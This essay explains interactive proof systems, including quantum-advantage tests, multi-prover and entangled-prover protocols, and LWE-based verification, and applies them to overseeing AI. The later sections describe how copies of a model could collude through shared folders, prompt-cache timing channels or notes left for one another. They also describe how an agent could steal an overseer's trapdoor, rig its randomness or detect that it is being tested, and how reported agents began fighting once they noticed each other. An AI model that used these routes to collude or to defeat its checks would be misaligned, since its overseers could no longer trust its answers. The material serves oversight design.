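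Classical processors also outperformed an IBM quantum computer on its own test in 2026. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, ran a 64-qubit circuit and certified that its fidelity was at least 0.349. Fidelity measures, from 0 to 1, how close the machine's state is to the ideal one. They first measured the fidelity of an easier version of the circuit, then added 314 gates that make simulation harder, in places where the gates would not affect the built-in error checks. In November, Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples on eight graphics processors in 864 seconds, against 870 for IBM's machine, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.908. For another of IBM's circuits, they needed 1,265 seconds, whereas the experimenters had estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

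None of this undermines IBM's fidelity certificate, but the certificate was never meant to catch a cheating operator. It assumes a particular model of the machine's noise, which does not cover made-up data. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* calls this the trusted-experimenter scenario and says that it is very easy to invent samples that pass such tests.

### Sound tests on real machines

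*Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026) defines a proof of quantumness as a test that an honest quantum computer almost always passes and every efficient classical prover almost always fails. Passing shows that the device is quantum, but not that it has answered any useful question correctly.

*Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements* (Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reports the first interactive tests of this sort, run on an ion-trap computer with up to 11 qubits and 145 gates. In one version, the device commits to an answer and then gets one of two follow-up questions. A classical device can always pass one and can guess the other correctly half the time. This gives p + 2q = 2, where p and q are the two pass rates, and for large enough problems the cryptography stops any efficient classical device from doing noticeably better. The ion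 trap exceeded this bound by more than six standard deviations in every run. A second version, based on factoring, succeeded for every number tried except 21, which needed the deepest circuit.

A laptop can factor 21, so at this size a classical device could cheat by breaking the cryptography. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a real test of quantum advantage would need about 1,600 qubits. *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation* (2022), by Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues, has the same limitation. They used eight trapped ions and a simplified form of Mahadev's protocol to check a computation on a single qubit. The cryptographic functions were fixed and acted on two-bit strings, so a dishonest device could have worked them out.

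In their data, noise made the verifier reject true claims from an honest prover, which is a failure of completeness. The circuit had one adjustable angle, and the right answer was "yes" for angles up to about 39 degrees. The verifier could certify "yes" only up to about 11 degrees, because errors in the extra steps the protocol requires pushed the measured energy too high.

Protocols in which the verifier can handle a few qubits cope with noise by mixing test rounds, whose results the verifier can predict, with the rounds that do the real computation. The verifier hides from the server which rounds are which, and accepts if the share of failed tests stays below a threshold. In *Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons* (2023), the chance of accepting a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and so does the chance of rejecting a server whose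 noise stays within the expected limit. According to the review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), the server in that experiment held only two ions, one of calcium as memory and one of strontium to connect it to the client's photons. An earlier all-photon experiment, in 2013, used four qubits.

The largest experiment with an untrusted server was not proven sound against every strategy. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine, which had about two seconds to answer each one. Simulating one circuit would have taken the supercomputer Frontier about 100 seconds. The team collected 30,010 samples, used supercomputers to score 1,522 of them, and got a cross-entropy score of 0.32, just above the required 0.3. From this they certified 71,313 bits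 of randomness. Their proof only covers servers that, for each circuit, either run it honestly or simulate it with methods as good as the client's. By their formula, a simulation method about fourteen times faster would let a server with Frontier's power reach the required score without a quantum computer.

In May 2025, *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* still described a convincing experimental demonstration of quantum advantage as elusive. Experiments had used machines that were either too small for the theorem to offer any protection, or large enough to be interesting but checked by tests that protected only against known attacks.

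### AI tests and trained opponents

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and counts how often it does well or badly. Like the 10,000-year estimate, the result covers only strategies that already exist. It gives no guarantee about next year's model, a new prover that may use different strategies. Hiding the tests among real work helps. In the quantum protocols, physics keeps the server from telling the two apart, but a language model can look for signs of a test in the text it reads.

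Training makes the problem worse. Many researchers worked for years to match the random-circuit experiments classically, but training a model to get high marks from a grader automatically searches for the grader's weaknesses, even if nobody wants it to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions some weaknesses that researchers have found in language models used as judges, such as favouring an answer because of its position, its length, or because the judge wrote it.

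Prover-verifier games use this search to train the verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. A large model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on data that included the latest solutions.

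The team then trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round of training, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round four. Some of the flaws also became harder for people to spot, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design problems.

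These results are useful, but Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family, and they say there is no simple way to test a verifier even against all of those. They do have a theorem that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then finds its best reply, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. This is the right order of play, but the theorem allows the prover to be any function, and nothing guarantees that training will find the best reply. In practice, the verifier is tested only against the best attacker that the training run produced.

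Hammond and Adam-Day prove a similar theorem and try several protocols. In their larger experiment, GPT-4o provers helped a weaker GPT-4o-mini verifier decide whether a Python program matched an English description. Half the programs contained a small planted bug. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. To get some idea of the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test item ten times and counted the items the verifier got wrong every time.

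That count matters more than the average accuracy. Repeating Freivalds' check works because every wrong matrix fails for at least half of the possible vectors. If a language model wrongly accepts an argument every time, asking it forty times won't reveal the error. Hammond and Adam-Day write that their methods should not be understood as guaranteeing safety.

Later work has clarified the gap but not closed it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proves another equilibrium theorem, for a game in which the dishonest player receives the true answer so that it doesn't waste effort trying not to give it by accident. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model challenge another over several rounds, but extra rounds help little when the verifier doesn't know the subject and is likely to miss a false claim in each round. The verifier's verdicts were little better than chance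 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, but much more accurate on graduate-level chemistry and physics.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, proves soundness against every strategy when the verifier is a person who may make mistakes. However, anyone using the theorem has to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets a check wrong. Adding checks is also more likely to make the verifier reject a true claim than it would be with a computer. The verifier rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so if the model and the person both do their part correctly 98% of the time in each round, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 45% chance of surviving forty rounds.

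### What the theorems assume

People can run empirical tests on tasks that no theorem covers, which include most of what they want from AI. Nobody has a sound protocol for deciding whether a program matches a loose English description, but Hammond and Adam-Day could still measure which protocols helped. Measuring how long an attacker needs to succeed is also informative. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and these ratings are useful even though they aren't proofs.

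Theorems also depend on evidence of this kind. If a protocol is sound only if learning with errors is hard, our confidence in it rests on many capable people having tried and failed to solve that problem efficiently. I think the theorem still gives much better assurance than an AI evaluation, because the doubt is concentrated in one public mathematical problem that anyone can attack, rather than spread over every task the testers left out and every model they haven't seen.

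Even an unconditional soundness theorem makes assumptions about the setting:

- The verifier runs exactly as its designers wrote it. If the prover can alter the program on the customer's laptop, the theorem is about a program that is no longer running.
- The verifier's coins are random, and the prover can't see them early.
- The prover affects the verifier only through the protocol's messages, which the verifier treats as data. Bribes, threats and files that run code when opened are all outside the model.

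Some protocols add conditions on the prover, for example that the verifier can rewind it to an earlier state.

These assumptions are fairly easy to meet for a quantum computer in a laboratory, since the machine only returns strings of bits. An AI agent, however, may be working on the same network as the program that checks it. A human verifier is even harder to protect, because a person checking an argument can also be persuaded by it. "Every prover" means every strategy within the protocol, so overseers have to secure the checker by ordinary means, such as a separate machine and restricted permissions, before the guarantee applies.

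## Keeping provers from communicating

In protocols with several provers, the verifier must also keep the provers from communicating while it questions them. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced these protocols and compared them to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have prepared a joint alibi, but neither can hear what the detective asks the other. Each therefore has to answer from a plan made in advance and can't adjust the story to fit the other's questions.

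In the formal model, the provers have unlimited computing power, and they may agree on a strategy and share an endless list of random numbers beforehand. Once questioning starts, they can't send each other messages or see each other's exchanges with the verifier, so each prover's answer depends only on its own questions and on what the provers shared.

### Ten clauses and two provers

The clause-and-variable game shows how a verifier can use this restriction. A clause is a condition such as "x or y or not z". A formula is a list of clauses, and it is satisfiable if setting each variable to true or false in some way satisfies every clause.

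There are eight ways to write a clause with x, y and z, negating some, all or none of them. Each clause rules out a different one of the eight settings of the variables. For example, "x or y or z" rules out the setting in which all three are false. So no setting satisfies all eight clauses. Adding two clauses about three other variables makes an unsatisfiable formula with ten clauses.

Suppose two provers, A and B, claim that this formula is satisfiable. In each round, the verifier does three things:

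1. It picks one of the ten clauses at random and asks A for the values of its three variables.
2. It picks one of those three variables at random and asks B for its value.
3. It accepts the round if A's values satisfy the clause and B's value matches A's.

If the formula were satisfiable, the provers could agree on a satisfying assignment beforehand and pass every round. This one is unsatisfiable, and B never learns which clause A received, so B's plan amounts to one fixed value for each variable. Those values violate at least one clause, which the verifier picks with probability at least 1/10. When it does, A must either give values that violate the clause or contradict B's plan on at least one variable, which the verifier asks B about with probability at least 1/3.

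The verifier therefore catches the provers with probability at least 1/30 in each round. Sharing random numbers doesn't help the provers, because every plan they could randomly choose has this weakness. They pass 100 rounds with probability at most (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3.4%. This limit holds even if they talk between rounds, because the verifier then picks new questions at random.

Two provers can do exactly this well. B answers "false" for x, y and z, which violates only the clause "x or y or z". When A receives that clause, it claims that x is true. The verifier catches the lie only if it picks that clause and asks B about x.

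Suppose A can send B one bit in each round, to signal whether it has received "x or y or z". When it has, B also says that x is true, and the pair passes every round. One bit per round therefore removes the guarantee, however many rounds are played. For other formulas the provers may need a few more bits, but telling B which clause A received is always enough.

For a formula this small the game is unnecessary, since the provers could send a satisfying assignment. Separating the provers becomes valuable when the assignment is too long for the verifier to read. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved around 1990 that MIP = NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. The simple game would not be enough for these problems, because a verifier choosing among exponentially many clauses might almost never pick a violated one. Their proof uses algebra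 to re-encode the assignment so that an error anywhere shows up in many places. One prover can convince the verifier only of claims in PSPACE, so adding another prover that is no more trustworthy considerably extends what the verifier can check. In the blog post _MIP*=RE_, Aaronson recalls that the theorem may have seemed comically remote from applications but led directly to the PCP theorem.

### Entangled provers

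Quantum provers can share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in ways that no shared plan can reproduce. Entanglement can't carry a message, so a ban on communication doesn't rule it out.

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, measures the difference. The verifier sends one random bit to A and another to B, and each replies with a bit. The replies must match unless both provers received a 1, in which case the replies must differ.

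Without entanglement, the provers can win at most 75% of the time. They can reach 75% by always answering 0, which loses only when both receive a 1. No plan wins in all four cases. To win the other three, A's reply to 0 must match both of B's replies, and A's reply to 1 must match B's reply to 0. But then A's reply to 1 also matches B's reply to 1, so they lose when both receive a 1.

With an entangled pair of qubits, the provers can win about 85.4% of the time. Each prover measures its qubit at an angle that depends on the bit it received, and the results match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the difference between the two angles. A uses 22.5° for a 0 and −22.5° for a 1, while B uses 0° and 45°. In three of the four cases, the angles are 22.5° apart, so the results match with probability 85.4%. When both bits are 1, the angles are 67.5° apart, so the results differ with probability 85.4%.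 The mathematician Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy does better.

Entanglement therefore lets provers beat some limits that a verifier might have relied on. Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani (2012) showed in *Classical command of quantum systems via rigidity of CHSH games* that the verifier can use entanglement too. They proved that if two devices win the CHSH game at a rate within ε of the maximum, about 85.4%, they must share a state close to a perfect entangled pair, with an error proportional to √ε, and must measure it in nearly the ideal way. If the devices win at close to that rate over a long series of games, they must hold many separate pairs and measure them one at a time. The verifier learns all this from the devices' replies alone.

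To run a circuit, the verifier tells B to measure its halves of the pairs so that A's halves end up in states that represent the circuit's gates. It then tells A to make joint measurements that connect each gate's output to the next gate's input. Most of the time, though, the verifier runs one of three tests instead:

- Both devices play the CHSH game.
- B prepares gate states while A plays.
- A makes connecting measurements while B plays.

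B receives the same kind of instructions when the verifier tests its preparation as it does in the real computation. The same is true of A when the verifier tests its connections, so neither device can behave well only when it is being tested. The work grows polynomially with the size of the circuit, but Reichardt and colleagues call the scheme impractical.

If the devices could talk, they could compare instructions and work out what the verifier was doing. They wouldn't even need to be quantum. A classical device that tells its partner which bit it received can win every CHSH game, or lose 14.6% of them on purpose to look quantum. Two devices in contact are effectively one device, and Reichardt and colleagues note that nobody can command a single black box in this way, because it might be simulating the quantum system classically. (Cryptographers have since found ways to replace the second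 prover with encryption.)

The class MIP* contains the problems that a classical verifier can check by questioning separated provers that share entanglement. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) explains that entanglement could have made this class smaller than MIP, by helping provers coordinate their lies, or larger, by letting the verifier ask harder questions. It turned out to be vastly larger. _MIP* = RE_ (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2021) proves that two entangled provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program eventually halts, however long that takes. RE is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can always be confirmed by running some program until it halts. The theorem does not give a way to prove that a program never halts.

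Aaronson points out that in any interesting case the provers would need astronomical amounts of computing power and entanglement. He also notes that stronger correlations would not help the verifier further. If the provers could share every correlation that cannot be used to send a message, including some that quantum mechanics forbids, the verifier could check only problems solvable in exponential time (the class EXP).

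Even in MIP*, the provers must not know each other's questions. In part of the proof, the provers generate their own questions from shared entanglement. Ji and colleagues explain that giving them the verifier's random choices instead would reveal both questions to each prover and let them easily defeat the protocol.

### Identical copies of an AI

Today's AI models run on classical computers, so the relevant results are the ones for provers without entanglement. Two copies of a model can serve as separate provers even if their identical weights and training make them think alike. The theorems already allow provers to share a plan and a list of random numbers in advance, which covers identical weights and a shared random seed. Each copy could work out what the other would probably say and coordinate on a lie without exchanging a message, but its answer would still depend only on its own question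 and on what the copies had in common beforehand. In the ten-clause game, the verifier would therefore still catch them with probability at least 1/30 per round.

Honest provers need a shared plan too. A satisfiable formula can have many satisfying assignments, and two honest copies that chose different ones would contradict each other.

Shared weights do undermine cruder methods. If an overseer accepts a contract whenever two copies of a model both say it is sound, copies that always say yes will pass. In the ten-clause game, the provers must satisfy the clauses as well as agree, and no consistent set of answers satisfies all ten. For the same protection, an overseer needs a claim that breaks into small checks, at least one of which fails for any consistent lie.

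The theorems no longer hold if the provers can communicate after the overseer has sent the questions. Two copies that can write to the same folder can play the ten-clause game perfectly, because one can record which clause it received before the other answers. Many AI agents have this kind of access. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes agents that communicate over a message bus, and others that build on each other's findings in shared storage. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a process that reviews agents' sessions and memory stores for patterns, including preferences shared across a team. These features help agents cooperate, which a multi-prover protocol has to prevent during questioning.

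Not telling the copies about each other is not enough, because they can discover each other on their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of Claude agents. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes one in which several agents had to rewrite the same program in different programming languages on one computer system. Nobody had told the agents about each other at the start, but they were fighting within four hours of noticing each other.

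### Separation by distance and by software

Physicists can stop provers from communicating without trusting the provers' equipment, because nothing travels faster than light. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues placed two provers 60 metres apart, each with its own verifier. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to cover that distance, and every answer arrived within 192 nanoseconds of the question, too soon for either prover to have heard from the other. The provers claimed to know how to colour a network of 588 points with three colours so that no line joined two points of the same colour. The test ran half a million rounds in about a second, and provers without entanglement had at most an e⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of cheating successfully. Nobody knows whether the protocol is secure against entangled provers. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge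 proofs with unconditional security* (2025), the verifiers check that the timing rules out communication before they check the answers.

Alikhani and colleagues' provers could answer this quickly because they used specialised chips to look up values prepared in advance. Language models are much slower. Light would take about 42 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,700 kilometres straight through the Earth from one side to the other. If a model needs longer than this to answer, the speed of light can't stop two copies on Earth from communicating before they answer. For a model that takes one second, the copies would have to be 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the Moon.

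Another advantage for AI overseers is that they often control the computers that run the provers. A model that only reads a prompt and returns text is fairly easy to isolate. The overseer can start two copies from the same saved state, give each its question, and block access to networks, files and tools until both have answered. Agents that search the web or run code are harder to isolate. The overseer could give each agent its own read-only copy of the data it needs, but an agent with live web access might leave a message where the other will look.

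Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked on a more general version of this problem, called confinement, which is how to run a program so that it can't leak information. *Time Protection* (2018) distinguishes storage channels, in which one program leaves information that another can read, from timing channels, in which one program affects how fast another runs. For instance, if two programs share a processor, one can slow the other down by filling the processor's fast memory, and the other can read the delay as a bit.

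Mathematical proofs can rule out some of these channels. The small operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that no information leaks through the stored data the kernel knows about. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that this proof does not cover timing, and aims to extend it to timing by using a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed turns on the processor.

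AI services can have timing channels of their own. Many providers cache prompts, saving part of the work on a prompt so that they can respond faster when it comes up again. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, found seven providers that shared such a cache among all their users. They were concerned about privacy, but two agents could also use the cache to communicate. One agent would submit an agreed prompt to send a 1, or do nothing to send a 0, and the other would then submit the same prompt and time the response. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, writes that most providers now keep separate caches for each account or organisation. This protects customers from each other, but an overseer would probably run both copies from one account, so the copies would still share a cache.

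Time limits can also help with software. A channel that carries one bit per minute is useless to provers that must answer within ten seconds. But an overseer who relies on a time limit has to know how fast the channel could be, which the physicists don't need to know.

The verifier can also pass messages by accident. An overseer who asks one copy, "The other copy says x is true. Do you agree?" has told it something about the other's answer and probably about its question. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) describes a subtler version of this mistake, in which a verifier links two provers by talking to one and then the other. It argues that soundness proofs had overlooked this possibility, but does not claim that any existing protocol is unsound. *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) proposes that the verifier compute each message to a prover only from what that prover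 has sent. Some protocols can safely break this rule, but they need a proof that the questions reveal nothing useful. Reichardt and colleagues argue that the questions in their protocol meet this condition.

### Questioning copies of a debater

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using separated copies in debate. They had run debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could exploit an ambiguous phrase by choosing its meaning only after a challenge.

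Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. If challenged, the debater defends the first count by listing 2, 3 and 5, or the second by listing 5 and 7. Each count looks right on its own, but the total includes 5 twice.

In cross-examination, the opponent can ask a copy of the debater, saved before the challenge, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes, the opponent attacks the addition, and if it says no, the opponent attacks the second count. The copy can't adjust its answer to suit the challenge, which it hasn't seen. The opponent can also put the same question to several copies that don't see each other's answers, and show the judge any contradiction. As in the ten-clause game, the debater has to answer from a plan, but here the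 opponent asks the questions and the judge sees only the answers that matter.

Keeping AI provers from communicating is easy because anyone who controls a model can save its state and restart it as often as they like, whereas nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A verifier can also rewind a single prover to a saved state and question it again without any opponent, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) proposes.

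Some later work uses the term "cross-examination" for disputes over single steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a model in which one debater states a probability for each successive bit of a computation, and the other can stop the debate to dispute a probability. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.

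The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wants results that relativise, and it treats competition between provers as a substitute for other features of the classical and quantum protocols. The standard proofs of IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and MIP* = RE do not relativise, because their algebra requires values that an oracle such as human judgement can't supply. The team matches each of these three theorems with a form of debate that handles the same class of problems and does relativise. Aaronson and colleagues' two-prover protocol for BQP also relativises.

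| Class of problems | Provers that may cooperate | Provers that compete |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers that cannot communicate | Two debaters that can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two provers that share entanglement but cannot communicate | Two debaters that can point to entries in an unlimited table |

The last form of debate is only of theoretical interest, since no computer has unlimited memory. Cross-examination is more practical, but it needs a stronger assumption about the provers than MIP = NEXP, which holds even if the two provers have agreed to deceive the verifier. The debate results assume that each debater tries as hard as possible to beat the other, so they give no protection if the debaters secretly cooperate. Identical weights are harmless in the ten-clause game, but they might make two debaters more likely to collude. Cross-examination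 also still requires keeping a debater's copies separate, because a debater that could leave notes for its copies could keep their answers consistent.

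## Cryptography as the weaker party's advantage

A verifier can also keep a single prover honest by knowing something the prover can't work out. This is possible even when the prover has far more computing power, because creating a puzzle together with its solution is often much easier than solving one. For example, anyone who multiplies two large primes on a laptop knows the factors of a number that no classical supercomputer can factor. Cryptographers call this kind of secret a trapdoor.

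A quantum computer could factor the number, so a verifier facing one needs a different puzzle. Urmila Mahadev used learning with errors (LWE).

### Equations with small errors

Suppose a verifier has two secret numbers, a and b, and calculates modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. It publishes three equations, each of which may be off by 1 in either direction:

- 5a + 2b ≈ 16
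- 3a + 8b ≈ 14
- 11a + 6b ≈ 6

If the equations were exact, anyone could solve the first two with school algebra. Doing so here gives 7 and 2, but the secret numbers are 4 and 9.

Multiplying the equations by 6, 2 and 3 and adding them makes the left side 69a + 46b, which is 0 modulo 23 whatever a and b are. The right side becomes 142, which is 4 modulo 23. So six times the first error, plus twice the second, plus three times the third must equal 4, and the only errors that fit are 1, −1 and 0. Once the verifier subtracts them, school algebra gives 4 and 9 for a and b.

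The multipliers 6, 2 and 3 are the trapdoor. In such a small example, anyone could find them or try all 529 pairs of numbers. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find small multipliers that make the coefficients cancel, but a verifier can choose the multipliers and the coefficients together. The attacks on LWE listed in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) require computation that grows roughly exponentially with the number of unknowns.

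### What Mahadev's protocol does with the secret

Mahadev's protocol starts from a history state, the quantum record of a circuit's run. Checking this state means measuring qubits, which a classical verifier can't do. The verifier has to ask the prover to measure them and then make sure the reported results are genuine.

For each qubit, the verifier wants one of two measurements. One finds whether the qubit is 0 or 1, and the other whether it is |0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩. No qubit has a definite answer to both, so a prover that could report whatever it liked could describe states that can't exist. The verifier therefore makes the prover commit to its qubit first. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, note that the protocol takes four messages. In a simplified form, they are:

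1. The verifier sends two functions, f₀ and f₁, built from LWE. Both are easy to compute, but working backwards from an output to an input is hard without the trapdoor.
2. The prover takes its qubit, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, and applies f₀ or f₁, depending on the qubit, to all possible inputs in superposition. It measures the output and sends the result, y.
3. The verifier flips a coin and asks for either a test or a measurement.
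4. The prover answers.

Each y comes from one input x₀ of f₀ and one input x₁ of f₁, so after the second step the prover holds the state α|0⟩|x₀⟩ + β|1⟩|x₁⟩. It can measure this state to learn x₀ or x₁, but the measurement destroys the other. The verifier can use the trapdoor to calculate both.

In a test round, the prover measures every qubit as 0 or 1 and sends back a bit b and a string x. The verifier checks that f_b(x) = y. In a measurement round, the prover makes the other kind of measurement on every qubit and sends back a bit c and a string d. The bit c is scrambled, and unscrambling it requires knowing where x₀ and x₁ differ.

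For example, suppose x₀ is 101 and x₁ is 011, which differ in the first two bits. If the original qubit was |0⟩ + |1⟩, then c is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits of d is 1, and 0 otherwise. So d = 100 gives c = 1, and d = 111 gives c = 0. If the qubit was |0⟩ − |1⟩, every c is flipped. Only the verifier can tell the two cases apart, because the prover doesn't know where x₀ and x₁ differ.

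To learn whether a qubit is 0 or 1, the verifier sends a different pair of functions in the first step. These two functions never give the same output, so y determines the bit, and the verifier can use the trapdoor to recover it. The prover can't tell which kind of pair it has received unless it can solve LWE.

A prover that nearly always passes the test must have x₀ or x₁ available. To fake a measurement result, it would also need to know something about how x₀ and x₁ differ. Mahadev proved that any efficient device that had both pieces of information could be turned into an efficient algorithm for LWE. So if LWE is hard, the prover's results must look like measurements of some real quantum state. When the claim is false, every real state fails the energy tests often enough for repeated tests to reveal the false claim. Quantum Frontiers points out that this state has to exist but doesn't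 have to match anything the prover prepared.

### Encryption in place of a second prover

In 2023 Yael Tauman Kalai, Alex Lombardi, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Lisa Yang found a more general method, a compiler that turns a game for two separated provers into a protocol for one. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting the data.

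To apply the method to the ten-clause game, the verifier encrypts a clause and sends it to the prover. The prover computes encrypted values for the clause's three variables, without decrypting the clause, and returns them. The verifier then asks, in plain text, for the value of one of those variables. By this point the prover has fixed its first answer, and it still can't tell which clause it received. The one bit that would let two provers win every round exists only in encrypted form. Unless the prover can break the encryption, the verifier catches it in at least about one round in thirty, just as it would catch two isolated provers.

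That guarantee applies to classical provers, which include today's AI models. Later work showed that some compiled games can also certify what a quantum prover did, as the CHSH game does for two separated devices.

Holler and Natarajan (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games*, used the compiler to make quantum verification much cheaper. For a circuit with g gates, they put the cost of Mahadev's protocol at about g³, partly because a false claim's minimum penalty shrinks as the circuit grows. The cost of their own protocol is g times a power of log g. For a million gates, g³ is 10¹⁸, so the difference is enormous. (By their count, the two-prover scheme of Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani costs at least g⁸¹⁹².)

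Holler and Natarajan began with a protocol by Anne Broadbent in which the verifier sends the prover qubits in secretly chosen states, some for testing and some for the real computation. They replaced the delivery of qubits with a compiled game. When the game ends, each of the prover's qubits is in one of ten states, chosen at random, and only the verifier knows which.

Mahadev's protocol always takes four messages, but the more efficient protocol takes more rounds for deeper circuits. It also needs a stronger assumption, that LWE resists even attacks that run for much longer than polynomial time. If LWE resists only polynomial-time attacks, its resource use rises slightly, to g^(1+ε) for any ε above zero.

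### What the secret can enforce

The honest prover in Mahadev's protocol has to be a quantum computer, so an AI running on ordinary chips can't be the prover. Overseers would instead use classical relatives of the protocol, such as the encrypted ten-clause game. They could also use a succinct argument, a short proof that someone carried out a long computation correctly, as blockchains already do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* explains that succinct arguments also rest on unproven assumptions. One of the more standard assumptions is that nobody can find two inputs that give the same output under a particular function.

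All these methods check whether the prover carried out a computation specified in advance. Suppose an overseer instead encrypts the question "Is the termination clause of this contract fair?" The encryption may stop the AI from matching this answer to its later ones, but the decrypted answer is still an opinion, and the overseer has no trapdoor for checking whether it is right.

Homomorphic encryption also requires the whole computation to be written as a list of gates. No such list exists for a lawyer's judgement, and a lawyer can't answer an encrypted question. Someone would have to ask the lawyer in plain text, and perhaps have the lawyer sign the answer so that the AI could not alter it.

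### Keeping the secret from an AI

A prover with the trapdoor could calculate x₀ and x₁ and choose its reply to produce any result it wanted. It could convince the verifier of anything, and the record of the conversation would look normal.

In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the customer can choose the random vector after the company has returned its answer, so there is no secret to steal beforehand. A trapdoor has to exist before the prover's first message and stay secret until its last. Tomer and Zhandry (2025), in *On the Cryptographic Foundations of Interactive Quantum Advantage*, help to explain why researchers have not removed this requirement. They study proofs of quantumness, which any protocol like Mahadev's also provides, and show that a four-message version in which the verifier makes all its random choices public would, if it had a common kind of security proof, yield a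 weak form of quantum money, banknotes that anyone can check but nobody can copy in bulk. Nobody knows how to make such money from standard lattice problems such as LWE.

The secret also limits who can rely on the result. If a company checks its own AI with a private trapdoor, a regulator who later reads the transcript can't rule out that the company gave the trapdoor to the AI.

An AI agent that can read the overseer's files could take the trapdoor. If it wrote the program that generates the trapdoor, it could also have made the "random" choices predictable. The safest arrangement is probably to use a separate computer that no AI can reach and generate a new trapdoor for every run. Some succinct arguments for classical computations avoid this problem because anyone can check them without a secret, but they still depend on a hardness assumption.

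### A prover that may be the better mathematician

The LWE assumption is a claim about every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. If it is true, being a brilliant mathematician doesn't help a prover. But our evidence for it is mostly a record of failed attacks. A quantum computer doesn't weaken this evidence, because it only runs the programs people give it. An AI prover might find an algorithm that everyone else had missed, as AI systems did several times in 2026.

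Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about formulas with three variables per clause, like the ten-clause one. According to the conjecture, deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable takes time exponential in the number of variables. A month after the two companies posted their proofs, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one. The new algorithms have no practical use so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, even with the paper's improvements, Anthropic's algorithm is worth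 using for general formulas only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

Cryptographers soon used the refutation. According to kjfriedo's Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum published a subexponential classical algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms at the end of October. The problem is to find how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself, given the starting point and the result. Much of the internet's encryption relies on this problem being hard. For well-chosen curves, the best classical attacks had previously taken exponential time.

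On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that AI had found for some relatives of LWE. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers. Both companies brought the switch to those standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

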